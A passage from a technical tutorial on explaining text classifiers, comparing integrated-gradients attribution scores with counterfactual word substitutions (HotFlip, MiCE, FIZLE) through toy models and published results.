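The normalisation also weakens the 2017 argument for the zero vector. Even if unimportant words have short vectors in T5, the normalisation rescales them to about the same size as the others before the first self-attention layer. Their shortness then matters only through the residual connection, which bypasses the normalisation.

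A baseline of padding tokens or sentinels largely avoids the difficulty, because the line between two non-zero vectors passes through zero only if they point in exactly opposite directions. If they are equally long and at right angles, for example, the normalised vector turns gradually from one to the other and is halfway between them at α = 0.5, so evenly spaced steps can follow the change.

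## Replacing a word to see whether the label changes

Counterfactual substitution replaces one or a few words, so the classifier runs only on real text and the problems with baselines and paths disappear. It needs no gradients, so it works even on a classifier that people can only reach through a website. The result is exact because the method runs the model on the edited text instead of estimating the output, but choosing the edit is hard.

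### Three demands on an edit

Most research looks for edits that cause a flip, which is a change in the predicted label. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, give the example of "I liked the movie", which a classifier labels positive, and "I hated the movie", which it labels negative. They write the search for such an edit as a minimisation problem:

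minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, f is the classifier, y′ is the other label and d measures the distance between two texts. The solution is the text closest to the original among those that get the other label.

A good edit should flip the label (validity) and change as little as possible (sparsity). McAleese and Keane add that the edited text should read like text the classifier would normally receive (plausibility). Sparsity matters because replacing the whole review with a different one would flip the label but explain nothing about the original. A string of odd words might also flip the label, but nobody could tell whether the meaning or the oddness was responsible, so the edit should be plausible too.

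Researchers measure validity by the flip rate, the share of edited texts that get a different label. For sparsity, they often use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For example, substituting one word out of four turns "I liked the movie" into "I hated the movie". They usually measure plausibility by perplexity, which is low when a language model such as GPT-2 predicts each word well from the words before it.

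An edit that leaves the label unchanged can also be informative. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between asking how to get a different prediction and asking how much one can change and still get the same prediction. Only edits that leave the label unchanged help answer the second question.

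### What to put in the word's place

"Changing a word" can mean at least four things. For "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film", they are:

| Replacement | New text | What the classifier has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral word | "a sometimes quiet film" | The rest of the review, with a word that carries little sentiment |
| The opposite | "a sometimes exciting film" | The rest of the review, with praise in place of the complaint |
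| A mask | "a sometimes ___ film" | The rest of the review, with a visible gap |
| Nothing (deletion) | "a sometimes film" | The rest of the review, closed up |

Replacing "tedious" with its opposite is the most likely to flip the label, but it adds praise as well as removing a complaint. A neutral word comes closer to removing the complaint alone, though a word that seems neutral to people can still push the model towards one label. "Quiet", for example, may well occur more often in favourable reviews than in hostile ones. Trying several neutral words is an easy way to check for this. If they give different labels, the choice of replacement matters as much as the removal of "tedious".

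Replacing a word with a mask avoids having to choose a substitute, but the classifier must have been trained on masked inputs. T5's training probably never included a sentinel, its mask token, after the prefix "sst2 sentence:", because the training examples for that task are whole sentences.

Deleting a word often breaks the grammar. Cheng and colleagues argue that arbitrary single-word edits tend to produce unnatural sentences unlike the model's training data, which makes the results hard to interpret. In their example, a patient reports "intense pain in the neck", and deleting "neck" leaves "in" without an object. Their software therefore analyses the grammar and groups words that must be removed together. By the same reasoning, deleting "tedious" should also delete "sometimes", which modifies it. The remaining phrase, "a film", is grammatical, but this edit can't separate the effects of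 the two words.

### How the margin decides the outcome

In the invented classifier with "dull" and "charming", the probability of "negative" is sigmoid(3d − c), which is 0.881 for a review with both words. If we replace "dull" with a word of weight 0, the probability falls to sigmoid(−1) = 0.269, which is below 0.5, so the label changes to "positive". If we replace "charming" instead, the probability rises to sigmoid(3) = 0.953 and the label stays "negative".

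The number inside the sigmoid is the logit difference, and its distance from 0 is the margin by which the label wins. Replacing "dull" with a neutral word always lowers this number by 3, but the label doesn't always flip. Suppose the model also knows the word "clumsy", which adds 1:

| Opinion words in the review | Logit difference before and after | Probability of "negative" before and after | Flip? |
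|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "charming" | 2 → −1 | 0.881 → 0.269 | Yes |
| "dull" | 3 → 0 | 0.953 → 0.500 | Tie |
| "dull", "clumsy" | 4 → 1 | 0.982 → 0.731 | No |

"Dull" has the same weight in all three reviews, but the label flips only in the one with a margin smaller than 3. Whether it flips therefore depends on the rest of the review as well as on the word, so the change in the logit difference is worth reporting along with the label. In this model that change is the same in every review, but in a real network it also depends on the surrounding words.

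The second row shows a tie, which a real classifier will rarely produce. A review without any opinion words should arguably get no label, but a two-label classifier has to give one. Suppose this classifier leans slightly towards "positive" on such a text, which subtracts 0.4 from the logit difference. Replacing "dull" in the second review then lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.931 to 0.401, and the label flips. With an equally slight lean towards "negative", the probability falls from 0.968 to 0.599, and the label stays. "Dull" adds the same amount to the logit difference in both cases, so whether the label flips depends on how the model leans on the remaining text. A "positive" label for "a sometimes quiet film" therefore need not mean that the model detected any praise.

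### Examples from Google's interpretability tool

The best-known worked examples come from Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, though none of its sentiment examples uses T5. In the tool's tutorial, replacing "tedious" with "exciting" in "a sometimes tedious film" changed the label, but replacing "sometimes" with "often" did not.

The tutorial also makes both changes at once. "A often exciting film" (the article is left unchanged) gets a positive label with slightly higher confidence than the version with "sometimes". This makes sense, because "often" strengthens the praise. The difference also shows that the frequency word affects the output, which label changes alone would not reveal, because swapping only that word never changed the label.

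The tutorial uses a negative sentence about an actress's performance, from another review, to test whether the classifier is biased against women. IG gives "actress" and "her" clearly positive scores, meaning that they count towards "negative", while LIME gives them small negative scores. When the two words are replaced with "actor" and "his", the label stays negative, the confidence is about the same and the word scores hardly change. This is strong evidence that the classifier shows no such bias on this sentence.

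The tutorial concludes that the model isn't displaying sexist behaviour in this example. That conclusion is reasonable, but the tutorial's test, that a sexist model should flip the label, is too demanding. A model could penalise actresses slightly in every review without flipping this label, because "hampered" largely determines it. The unchanged confidence is better evidence than the unchanged label, but it comes from only one sentence. A check for bias would need to repeat the swap on many reviews, including some close to the threshold.

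In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) wanted to know how well a sentiment classifier handles negation. Their model was BERT, a transformer that reads text but doesn't generate it. It correctly labelled all 56 sentences containing "not" in the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then examined one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The word scores suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most.

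Deleting "not" from "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" produced a strongly positive prediction. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" while keeping "not" produced a mildly positive one. A model that counted "not" and "worst" as two complaints would have stayed negative. The mildness is also encouraging, because "not the worst" is faint praise. Two edits to one sentence don't establish that BERT understands negation, which is a hard case for both word scores and substitutions, but they are more specific evidence than 56 correct labels.

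### Estimating the best replacement with HotFlip

People can think of a few replacements to try, but there are far more. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token sentence has about 320,000 single-token replacements and about 46 billion two-token replacements. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to avoid running the model on every replacement.

They represent the word at position i as a long vector with one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 for the word that is there and 0 for all the others. Replacing word a with word b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. If J is the model's loss, which grows as the probability of the original label falls, the estimated change is

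change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_i^(b) − ∂J/∂x_i^(a)

The two terms are the rates at which the loss changes with b's entry and with a's. For a model that looks up embeddings, their difference equals the dot product of the gradient at position i and the difference between the two words' embeddings. One forward and one backward pass supply the gradients for every position, so the program can rank all 320,000 replacements at once and pick the one with the largest estimated increase in loss.

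To make several replacements, HotFlip uses beam search. At each step, it keeps the few most promising edited texts, recomputes the gradients for each and makes one more change.

The ranking can be useful even when the estimates are poor. In the review with "dull" and "charming", the loss for "negative" is −ln(0.881) = 0.127. Replacing "dull" with a neutral word raises the loss to 1.313, an increase of 1.19, but the formula predicts an increase of only 0.36. For an opposite word with weight −3, the true increase is 3.89 and the prediction is 0.72. Both estimates are much too low because the gradient is small at the original review and grows as the label becomes less certain, but they correctly rank the opposite word above the neutral one. In a deep network the order can be wrong too, so the final step has to be running the model on the edited text.

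Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for adversarial attacks, which are meant to make a classifier fail without changing what the text means to a person. In most of their experiments, they changed single letters. For whole words, they allowed a replacement only if its embedding was close to the original's and it was the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. *OutFlip* (2021) restates the formula with the first two of these conditions. On movie reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues succeeded by changing one or two words in only 41 reviews, 2 per cent of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

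In one of the 41, "good" becomes "terrific" in a sentence saying that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse movie. The review is just as hostile afterwards, but the stronger word changes the label. Someone who wants an explanation would drop the requirement that the replacement preserve the meaning, since changing "good" to "bad" is a reasonable edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect a classifier to change its label in that case.

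### Rewriting with a second model

HotFlip may choose a word that makes no sense in context. One remedy is to let a language model propose the new words. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) use T5 to propose the edits. The classifier under study is a RoBERTa model with 95.9 per cent accuracy on IMDB movie reviews.

They first train the editor. The program hides 20 to 55 per cent of a review's tokens, choosing those with the largest gradients, and T5 learns to restore them when given the review's label. To explain a decision, MiCE then works as follows:

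1. Hide some of the review's tokens, again those with the largest gradients.
2. Put the opposite label in front and have T5 fill the gaps, 15 times.
3. Run the classifier on each result.
4. Repeat with larger or smaller shares of hidden tokens, up to 55 per cent, to find a small share that suffices.
5. If no version flips the label, keep the three best and start another round, up to three in total.

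On 5,000 IMDB reviews, MiCE flipped every label while changing 17 to 19 per cent of the words on average. The edited reviews were about as predictable to a language model as the originals. When Ross and colleagues skipped training the editor, MiCE still flipped 99.5 per cent of the labels but changed 36 per cent of the words. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the size of an edit depends on the editor as well as on the classifier's sensitivity, and a small edit might have flipped the label even where the editor made a large one.

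Ross and colleagues concede that their edits aren't strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have flipped the label on its own. Anyone can check this by undoing the changes one at a time. The search is also slow, taking about 15 seconds for an average review.

One edit changes "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of an enthusiastic review. The classifier switches to "negative", although the rest of the text is still full of praise. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5 per cent of the words. When the target label was "negative", "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were among the tokens MiCE removed most often relative to their frequency. When the target was "positive", "4/10" ranked first. Although the edit looks trivial to people, it identifies a real fault in the classifier, which had apparently learned to rely more on the rating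 than on the rest of the review.

General-purpose language models have made the training step optional. FIZLE instructs a chat model to edit the text as little as possible so that the label changes. In a "guided" version, the chat model first lists the important words and then edits some of them. Neither version uses the classifier's gradients. However, the chat model may not follow instructions exactly. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) reports that a model told to replace only masked words occasionally replaced others too, so comparing the two texts word by word is a useful check before attributing a flip to a particular change.

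### Comparisons of the methods

McAleese and Keane tested five methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 from QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Three of the methods were HotFlip and the two versions of FIZLE, which used GPT-4 Turbo. The other two were CLOSS and Polyjuice. CLOSS uses a masked language model to suggest words that fit the context, then estimates how much each one contributes to changing the label. Polyjuice is a GPT-2 model trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. HotFlip and CLOSS could change at most 30 per cent of the tokens.

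| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity to the original | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.86 | 653 | 0.88 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.75 | 489 | 0.99 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.53 | 139 | 0.39 |
| FIZLE, simple | 0.88 | 0.70 | 277 | 0.42 |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.72 | 312 | 0.26 |

No method did best on all three criteria. HotFlip's edits to sentiment sentences were the smallest but also the least natural. The chat model wrote better English and did well on sentiment, where the decisive words are easier to guess, but it failed on most QNLI pairs. McAleese and Keane suggest that access to the gradients matters more when those words are hard to guess.

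Polyjuice's low perplexity is less impressive than it looks, because Polyjuice rewrote the sentences more heavily than any other method. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of about 310 for unedited SST-2 sentences. McAleese and Keane used medians, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a score far below 310 probably means that the method replaced the reviewer's style with something blander.

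These results are now mostly of historical interest, because newer work lets the language model revise a failed edit. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) run the classifier on each edit, stopping if the label changes and otherwise returning the edit to the language model with feedback. On IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier, three language models of increasing size flipped 58.5, 68.4 and 92.4 per cent of the labels with a single FIZLE prompt. With repeated attempts and written criticism from the same language model, the rates were 98.4, 98.0 and 99.6 per cent. The smallest model gained the most, which suggests that repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model. On the harder task of judging how two sentences relate, the loop helped a lot but still left many labels unchanged.

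A flip rate can also be measured on a different classifier from the one being explained. *FitCF* reports rates of 89 to 100 per cent on SST-2 for its own prompting method, against 29 per cent for Polyjuice and 47 per cent for BAE, an attack that replaces words with BERT's suggestions. But the language model that wrote each edit was also used to check whether the label had changed. The high rates show that these models usually assign the new label to their own edits, but not that a separate BERT or T5 classifier would do the same.

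That setup makes sense when the language model is itself the classifier being explained. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters to label movie reviews, edit them to reverse the label and then label the edited versions. Small models did this poorly, even though the labels were their own. The smallest Llama model reversed its label in 4 per cent of cases and the largest in 89 per cent, while the smallest and largest Qwen models did so in 12 and 87 per cent.

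Their example also shows that a model's "minimal" edit can change most of a sentence. The original is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience," and the edited version is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The edited version is labeled positive, as intended, but the edit replaced every complaint, so it doesn't show whether changing "dull" alone would have been enough.

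### What a flip proves

If replacing a word flips the label, the replacement must have caused the change, because nothing else differs between the two runs. This assumes that the classifier always gives the same output for the same text. A flip is stronger evidence than a word score, but it applies only to that edit of that review.

If replacing a word changes the label, that doesn't prove the original word was the sole reason for the label. In the gangster-movie review, deleting "not" flips the label, and so does replacing "ultimate" with "worst", so neither word can be the only one that mattered. There are even more ways to flip the label of a longer review. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 IMDB reviews where both had flipped the label with edits of similar size. On average, MiCE had changed only 30 per cent of the words that the humans changed.

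A flip also doesn't always show that the old word supported the old label, since the new word may have caused the flip. In the review with "dull" and "clumsy", replacing "dull" with a neutral word leaves the label negative, with a probability of 0.731. Replacing it with "gripping", which has a weight of −3, lowers the probability of the negative label to 0.119 and flips the label. Even replacing a neutral word with "gripping" can flip a review if the margin is below 3. In McAleese and Keane's "loved" and "hated" example, the label depends on which of the two verbs the sentence contains, which is a more accurate description than their claim that the verb clearly causes the output.

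The classifier's label can also flip when people would read the same sentiment in the text. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 people label texts that language models had edited to reverse their meaning. People agreed that the sentiment had changed in 42 to 67 per cent of FIZLE's edits to SST-2 sentences, depending on which language model wrote them. The rates according to various classifiers differed from these by 15 to 43 percentage points. The human figures are based on 45 sentences per language model, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. An edit that flips the classifier's label without changing the sentiment is a failure as new training data, but it may be the most useful kind for explaining the classifier, as "4/10" was.

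An unchanged label proves even less than a changed one, because it rules out only the replacements that were tried. Replacing a different word, or two words together, might have changed the label. For example, if a review contains two redundant complaints, the label can stay negative when either one alone is replaced.

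## When a word's score and the effect of replacing it differ

Replacing a word in a negative review may not flip the label, even if integrated gradients (IG) gives that word a much higher score than the others. We can infer a flip from the IG score only if we assume that replacing the word lowers the target score by about as much as its IG score, and that this drop is larger than the margin by which "negative" wins. That margin depends on the rest of the review. The first assumption is true under conditions we can state exactly, but it is false in general.

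### When the score equals the effect

Suppose that the target score is a sum of separate word effects:

F(x) = c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_k(x_k)

Here x_i is the vector of word i, h_i is a function of that word alone, and c is a constant. The functions don't have to be linear. The gradient for word i depends only on h_i, so the other words have no influence on its IG score. Applying completeness to h_i alone gives

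IG_i = h_i(x_i) − h_i(x′_i)

Replacing word i with its baseline value x′_i lowers F by this amount, so the word's score equals the effect of replacing it. For example, the classifier with "dull" and "charming" has the logit difference 3d − c. "Dull" gets a score of +3, and replacing it with a neutral word lowers the difference by 3. In a model like this, a replacement flips the label if the word's score is larger than the logit difference. If even the highest score is smaller than the difference, no single replacement of this kind can flip the label.

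A word's score matches the effect of replacing it only if the new word equals the baseline, because IG never evaluates the model at any other replacement. Replacing "dull" with "gripping", which has a weight of −3, lowers the logit difference by 6, and the score of +3 for "dull" isn't enough to predict that drop.

The target also has to be a sum, which the probability is not, even in this simple classifier. "Dull" has a score of +0.571 for the probability of "negative", but replacing it with a neutral word lowers the probability by 0.612. "Charming" has a score of −0.190, but replacing it raises the probability by only 0.072. IG gets the signs and the order right here, but not the amounts.

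A word's score also equals the effect of replacing it when the baseline differs from the input only in that word, however the words combine. Suppose the baseline for "a sometimes tedious film" is "a sometimes exciting film", and each adjective is a single token. By completeness, "tedious" gets the entire change in the output, as Sundararajan and colleagues remark. As with Sequential IG, though, subtracting the two outputs gives the same number without any gradients.

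IG is more useful when an edit changes several words, as MiCE's edits usually do. With the edited review as the baseline, IG divides the change in output among the words that differ. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses such baselines for medical data. It argues against showing people the raw difference between the original and the edited input, which can include artefacts of the editing process that hardly affect the decision. IG could similarly help separate the changes that flipped a review's label from changes of style, provided that the two versions line up token by token.

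### Two complaints where one would be enough

The following invented classifier has a score for negativity that can't rise above 1:

negativity = min(1, a + b)

Here a is 1 if the review contains "awful", b is 1 if it contains "boring", and the label is "negative" when the score is above 0.5. A review with both words has a score of 1, and the baseline with neither has a score of 0.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features increase equally, so their sum reaches 1 halfway. The gradient for each word is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so it averages 0.5, and IG gives "awful" and "boring" 0.5 each.

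Replacing only "awful" with a neutral word leaves the score at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, as does replacing only "boring". Replacing both lowers the score to 0, so together the two words account for the whole score.

This is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the discussion of saturation, with x = a + b. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so it fails to explain how the output rose from 0 to 1. But it correctly predicts that removing one complaint leaves the score unchanged, because the score is still saturated afterward.

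Redundancy can also make the ranking misleading. Suppose a third complaint, "overlong", adds 0.4 to the score, and the threshold is 1.2. A review with all three words has a score of 1.4, and IG gives "awful" and "boring" 0.5 each and "overlong" 0.4. Replacing just "awful" or just "boring" leaves the review's score at 1.4, but replacing "overlong", the word with the lowest IG score, reduces it to 1.0 and flips the label.

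### A word that matters and scores zero

Negation causes a different kind of error. Let n be 1 if the review contains "not" and b be 1 if it contains "bad", and suppose that

negativity = b − 2nb

The classifier labels a text "negative" if its score is above 0 and "positive" if it is below 0. "Bad" alone scores +1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not bad" scores −1, which counts as mild praise.

On the straight line from a baseline with neither word to the input with both, n and b both equal α. The gradient for "not" is −2b, or −2α, which averages to −1. The gradient for "bad" is 1 − 2n, or 1 − 2α, which falls steadily from +1 to −1 and averages to 0. IG therefore gives "not" a score of −1 and "bad" a score of 0, and these sum to the correct total of −1.

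"Bad" has an IG score of 0, but replacing it with a neutral word changes the classifier's score from −1 to 0. An IG score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a word has no influence. "Bad" scores 0 because it raises negativity on the first half of the line and lowers it by the same amount on the second half. Removing "not" changes the classifier's score from −1 to +1, which flips the label and is twice the change that the IG score of "not" suggests.

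Real classifiers differ in how they handle such phrases. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two models trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. DistilBERT labelled it positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, while a convolutional network, an older and simpler design, labelled it negative with 97.6 per cent. The paper extends IG from single words to pairs. For DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" together had a positive effect. For the convolutional network, most pairs had a negative effect, such as "movie" with "bad", so it had apparently not learned the negation.

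### How the shared part gets divided

Redundancy and negation are both interactions, meaning that the effect of one word depends on whether the other is present. For two words, four runs of the model are enough to measure this:

interaction = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

The result is 0 if the effects of the two words are additive. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "awful" and "boring", and −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2 for "not" and "bad".

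In both examples, IG gives each word the effect it would have alone plus half of the interaction. But the interaction needs both words, so replacing either one removes all of it. The amount by which the output falls when a word is replaced is therefore

fall = IG score + ½ × interaction

For "awful" this is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For "bad" it is 0 − 1 = −1, so replacing it raises the output by 1, and for "not" it is −1 − 1 = −2. IG divides the interaction equally in these functions but can divide it unevenly in others. Shapley values equal the IG scores in both examples, so switching to them would not help.

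An explanation can address this by reporting the interaction between words separately. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) does this for the change between an original input and an edited one, and notes that IG divides such a change among features without separating what they contribute jointly. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they did not address interactions. But a review of 25 words has 300 pairs, as well as larger groups, so a full account would be long.

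### Necessary words and sufficient words

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference using two concepts from the theory of causation, necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary for a label (a "but-for" cause) if changing that feature alone changes the label. The value is sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the label however the other features change.

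"Awful" is sufficient for the negative label in the redundancy example, but it isn't necessary. The earlier classifier n × g, which detects "not good", is the reverse. Both words are necessary and neither is sufficient. IG nevertheless gives the same scores in the two cases:

| Classifier | IG scores | Score after replacing one word | Score after replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b), "awful" and "boring" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
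| n × g, "not" and "good" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether replacing one word would remove all of the negativity or none of it.

Mothilal and colleagues also use a weaker notion, the actual cause, which has to be necessary under at least one setting of the other features. "Awful" qualifies, because the label would depend on it if "boring" were absent. This fits the intuition that both words matter, but it doesn't show which edit will change the label.

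In a real model, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. To measure a feature's necessity, Mothilal and colleagues let a counterfactual search program change only that feature, and counted how often it found distinct inputs that changed the label. To measure sufficiency, they kept the feature fixed, let the program change all the others, and measured how much its success rate fell. They tested the top three features according to LIME and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, on 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit.

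On the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and many had one below 30 per cent. When the program could change only the features outside the top three, it almost always succeeded. On two datasets, keeping a top feature fixed hardly hindered the search, so sufficiency was close to 0. On the third, a loan grade assigned by the lender dominated the scores, but its sufficiency was still below 20 per cent when the program searched for varied counterfactuals.

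Some of these numbers look worse than they are. The German data has 20 features, so the test compares changing one feature with changing up to 17 at once. The search also had to find up to eight different label changes per case, but a loan grade with seven levels has only six alternatives, so changing the grade alone can't produce eight. Mothilal and colleagues found that necessity generally rose with a feature's rank, so the scores were some guide to which single feature to change. They didn't test IG or any text, though *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also reports that many common explanation methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably.

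*GradCFA* (2026) found a much closer match on similar data. Keeping the highest-scoring feature fixed cut the search's success rate to 18 per cent on a dataset about obesity, and keeping the second-highest fixed cut it to 54 per cent on credit approvals. But its scores reflect how much each feature contributed to generating counterfactuals, so we would expect close agreement.

Another remedy is to examine sets of features instead of scoring features one at a time, as *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) does. This can reveal interactions between features. For example, the set containing "awful" and "boring" is necessary for the negative label, although neither word is necessary on its own.

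### What the impossibility theorem proves

The two classifiers in the table above have the same scores but behave differently. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. It considers someone who sees only the attribution scores and has to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near the input, such as whether the output rises if a feature increases slightly.

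Sensitivity is the probability that this person detects the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that they rule it out when the model doesn't, each measured on the model where it is lowest. For any method that is complete and linear, which includes IG and SHAP, the two can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

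The theorem assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and networks with ReLUs can compute those. An invented example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows the idea:

- The first model is f(x) = x, which rises all the way to 1.
- The second rises with a slope of 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, then falls with a slope of −2 and is back at 1 when x = 1.

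Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so by completeness IG gives x a score of +1 in both models. But increasing x slightly beyond 1 raises the first output and, if the slope continues, lowers the second. The argument extends to many features, because when a model adds up one function per feature, IG gives each feature the score it would have alone.

This is consistent with the additive case at the start of the section. The score of +1 correctly predicts the effect of returning x to the baseline in both models, but it gives no information about any other change, and most edits to a review don't end at the baseline.

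The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that IG fails on a typical sentiment classifier. IG may work much better on a trained network. The theorem also assumes continuous features, whereas a word is either present or absent, and it doesn't apply to linear models because they aren't varied enough. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images. For text, the theorem is probably best read as a warning that completeness and linearity don't guarantee anything about how edits change the classifier's output. This still matters because those two axioms are much of the reason for choosing IG.

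The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. In the one-feature example, the gradient at the input is +1 for the first model and −2 for the second, so it gives the right answer about small changes. It also does well in some of the word examples, where the last column is the fall in the target score when a neutral word replaces the original:

| Target score | Word | IG | Gradient times input | Actual fall |
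|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | "awful" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| n × g | "good" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| b − 2nb | "not" | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| b − 2nb | "bad" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| sigmoid(3d − c) | "dull" | 0.571 | 0.315 | 0.612 |
| sigmoid(3d − c) | "charming" | −0.190 | −0.105 | −0.072 |

The gradient is exact in the first four rows because the output changes at a constant rate as one word goes from present to absent. With the sigmoid the rate varies, and IG comes closer than the gradient to the actual change for "dull". With a single saturated feature, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient predicts no change, but the output falls by 1 when x is set to 0. Neither method is a reliable substitute for trying the edit. To answer a specific question about a model's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that question.

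### Is it fair to expect scores to predict edits?

A defender of IG can reply that none of this is a fault, because the method divides a total among features and does so correctly in every example above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* supports this reply. It defines attribution as splitting one prediction into contributions, and a causal effect as the change that would follow from altering a feature. It describes confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

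It also warns that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Those assumptions matter for questions about the world, such as whether a borrower with a higher income would also have had less debt. We don't need assumptions about how people write reviews to test a classifier, because we can change a word, leave the rest alone and run the model.

I think the reply is right about the mathematics of IG, but it concedes a lot.

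The scores are certain to predict the effect of only one edit, replacing every word with the baseline at once, and few people want to know about that edit. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original argument for the method. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by saying that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without it. A reader who learns that "awful" contributed 0.5 will naturally make the same comparison and expect the classifier's output to change if "awful" is removed.

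### Using the scores to search for a flip

Even when scores don't predict an edit's effect, they may help find an edit that changes the label. A search can try editing high-scoring words and discard any edit that leaves the label the same. MiCE does this with gradients. Wang and colleagues compared several sources of scores in *FitCF*.

ZeroCF, the simple version of the method, computes word scores for a BERT classifier with the plain gradient, IG, LIME or SHAP. It then gives a language model the text, its label and the highest-scoring words, and asks for a minimal edit that changes the label. The full version, FitCF, adds examples of earlier edits to the prompt, after checking that each one flipped BERT's label. Both versions were tested on SST-2 and on AG News, where the classifier sorts news stories into four topics.

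These are the flip rates in per cent, averaged here over the three language models that wrote the edits. In the first row, from the rival method FIZLE, the language model chose the important words itself:

| Source of the words | SST-2, ZeroCF | SST-2, FitCF | AG News, ZeroCF | AG News, FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (FIZLE) | 91.4 | | 54.7 | |
| Gradient | 85.5 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 75.8 |
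| IG | 94.2 | 95.2 | 57.0 | 65.2 |
| LIME | 90.8 | 95.3 | 58.8 | 65.5 |
| SHAP | 91.2 | 95.3 | 59.5 | 65.0 |

Without examples, IG did best on sentiment, about 3 percentage points ahead of SHAP and nearly 9 ahead of the gradient. With examples, the four methods were practically equal. The gradient's lead on AG News comes from one language model, which flipped 77 per cent of the labels with gradient scores and 39 to 45 per cent with the others. But with gradient scores, it changed almost as many words as the original texts contained, about three times as many as with the other methods. Rewriting a whole story easily changes its topic, so this result doesn't show that the gradient found the right words.

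Wang and colleagues also tested example edits generated from prompts that don't name any important words. With the largest language model, the flip rate on SST-2 fell by 2.5 points for the gradient, by at most 1 point for LIME and SHAP, and not at all for IG. A language model can evidently infer which words carry the sentiment of a short review. On AG News, the flip rate fell by 35.5 points for the gradient but by less than 5 for each of the other methods.

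The comparison is also a weak test of the scores because they describe BERT, while the language model judged its own edits. A method could describe BERT perfectly and still give poor hints about a different model. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the scores and the quality of the edits, but two unrelated rankings of four methods match perfectly one time in 24, and checking several measures, as they did, makes a chance match more likely. They also name different methods as best, IG and LIME in one place and LIME and SHAP in another.

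One of their measures tests whether words with high scores also have large effects. They ranked the words once by score and once by how much deleting each one changed the output, then computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. On SST-2, τ was −0.03 for the gradient, 0.21 to 0.22 for IG, 0.25 for SHAP and 0.29 for LIME. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.22 means the two rankings put 61 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

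## Tests of whether the scores are faithful

*FitCF* compares word scores with the effect of deleting each word, which is one way to test whether the scores are faithful. Researchers have devised many other tests. IG does well on some tests and no better than random numbers on others, and the tests themselves cause part of this disagreement.

### Why there is no answer key

We can grade a sentiment classifier by comparing its labels with labels people gave. We have no similar reference for word scores, because agreement with the words people mark shows only that the scores are plausible. Even a function simple enough to read may have several defensible sets of scores, as the disagreement between IG and Shapley values showed.

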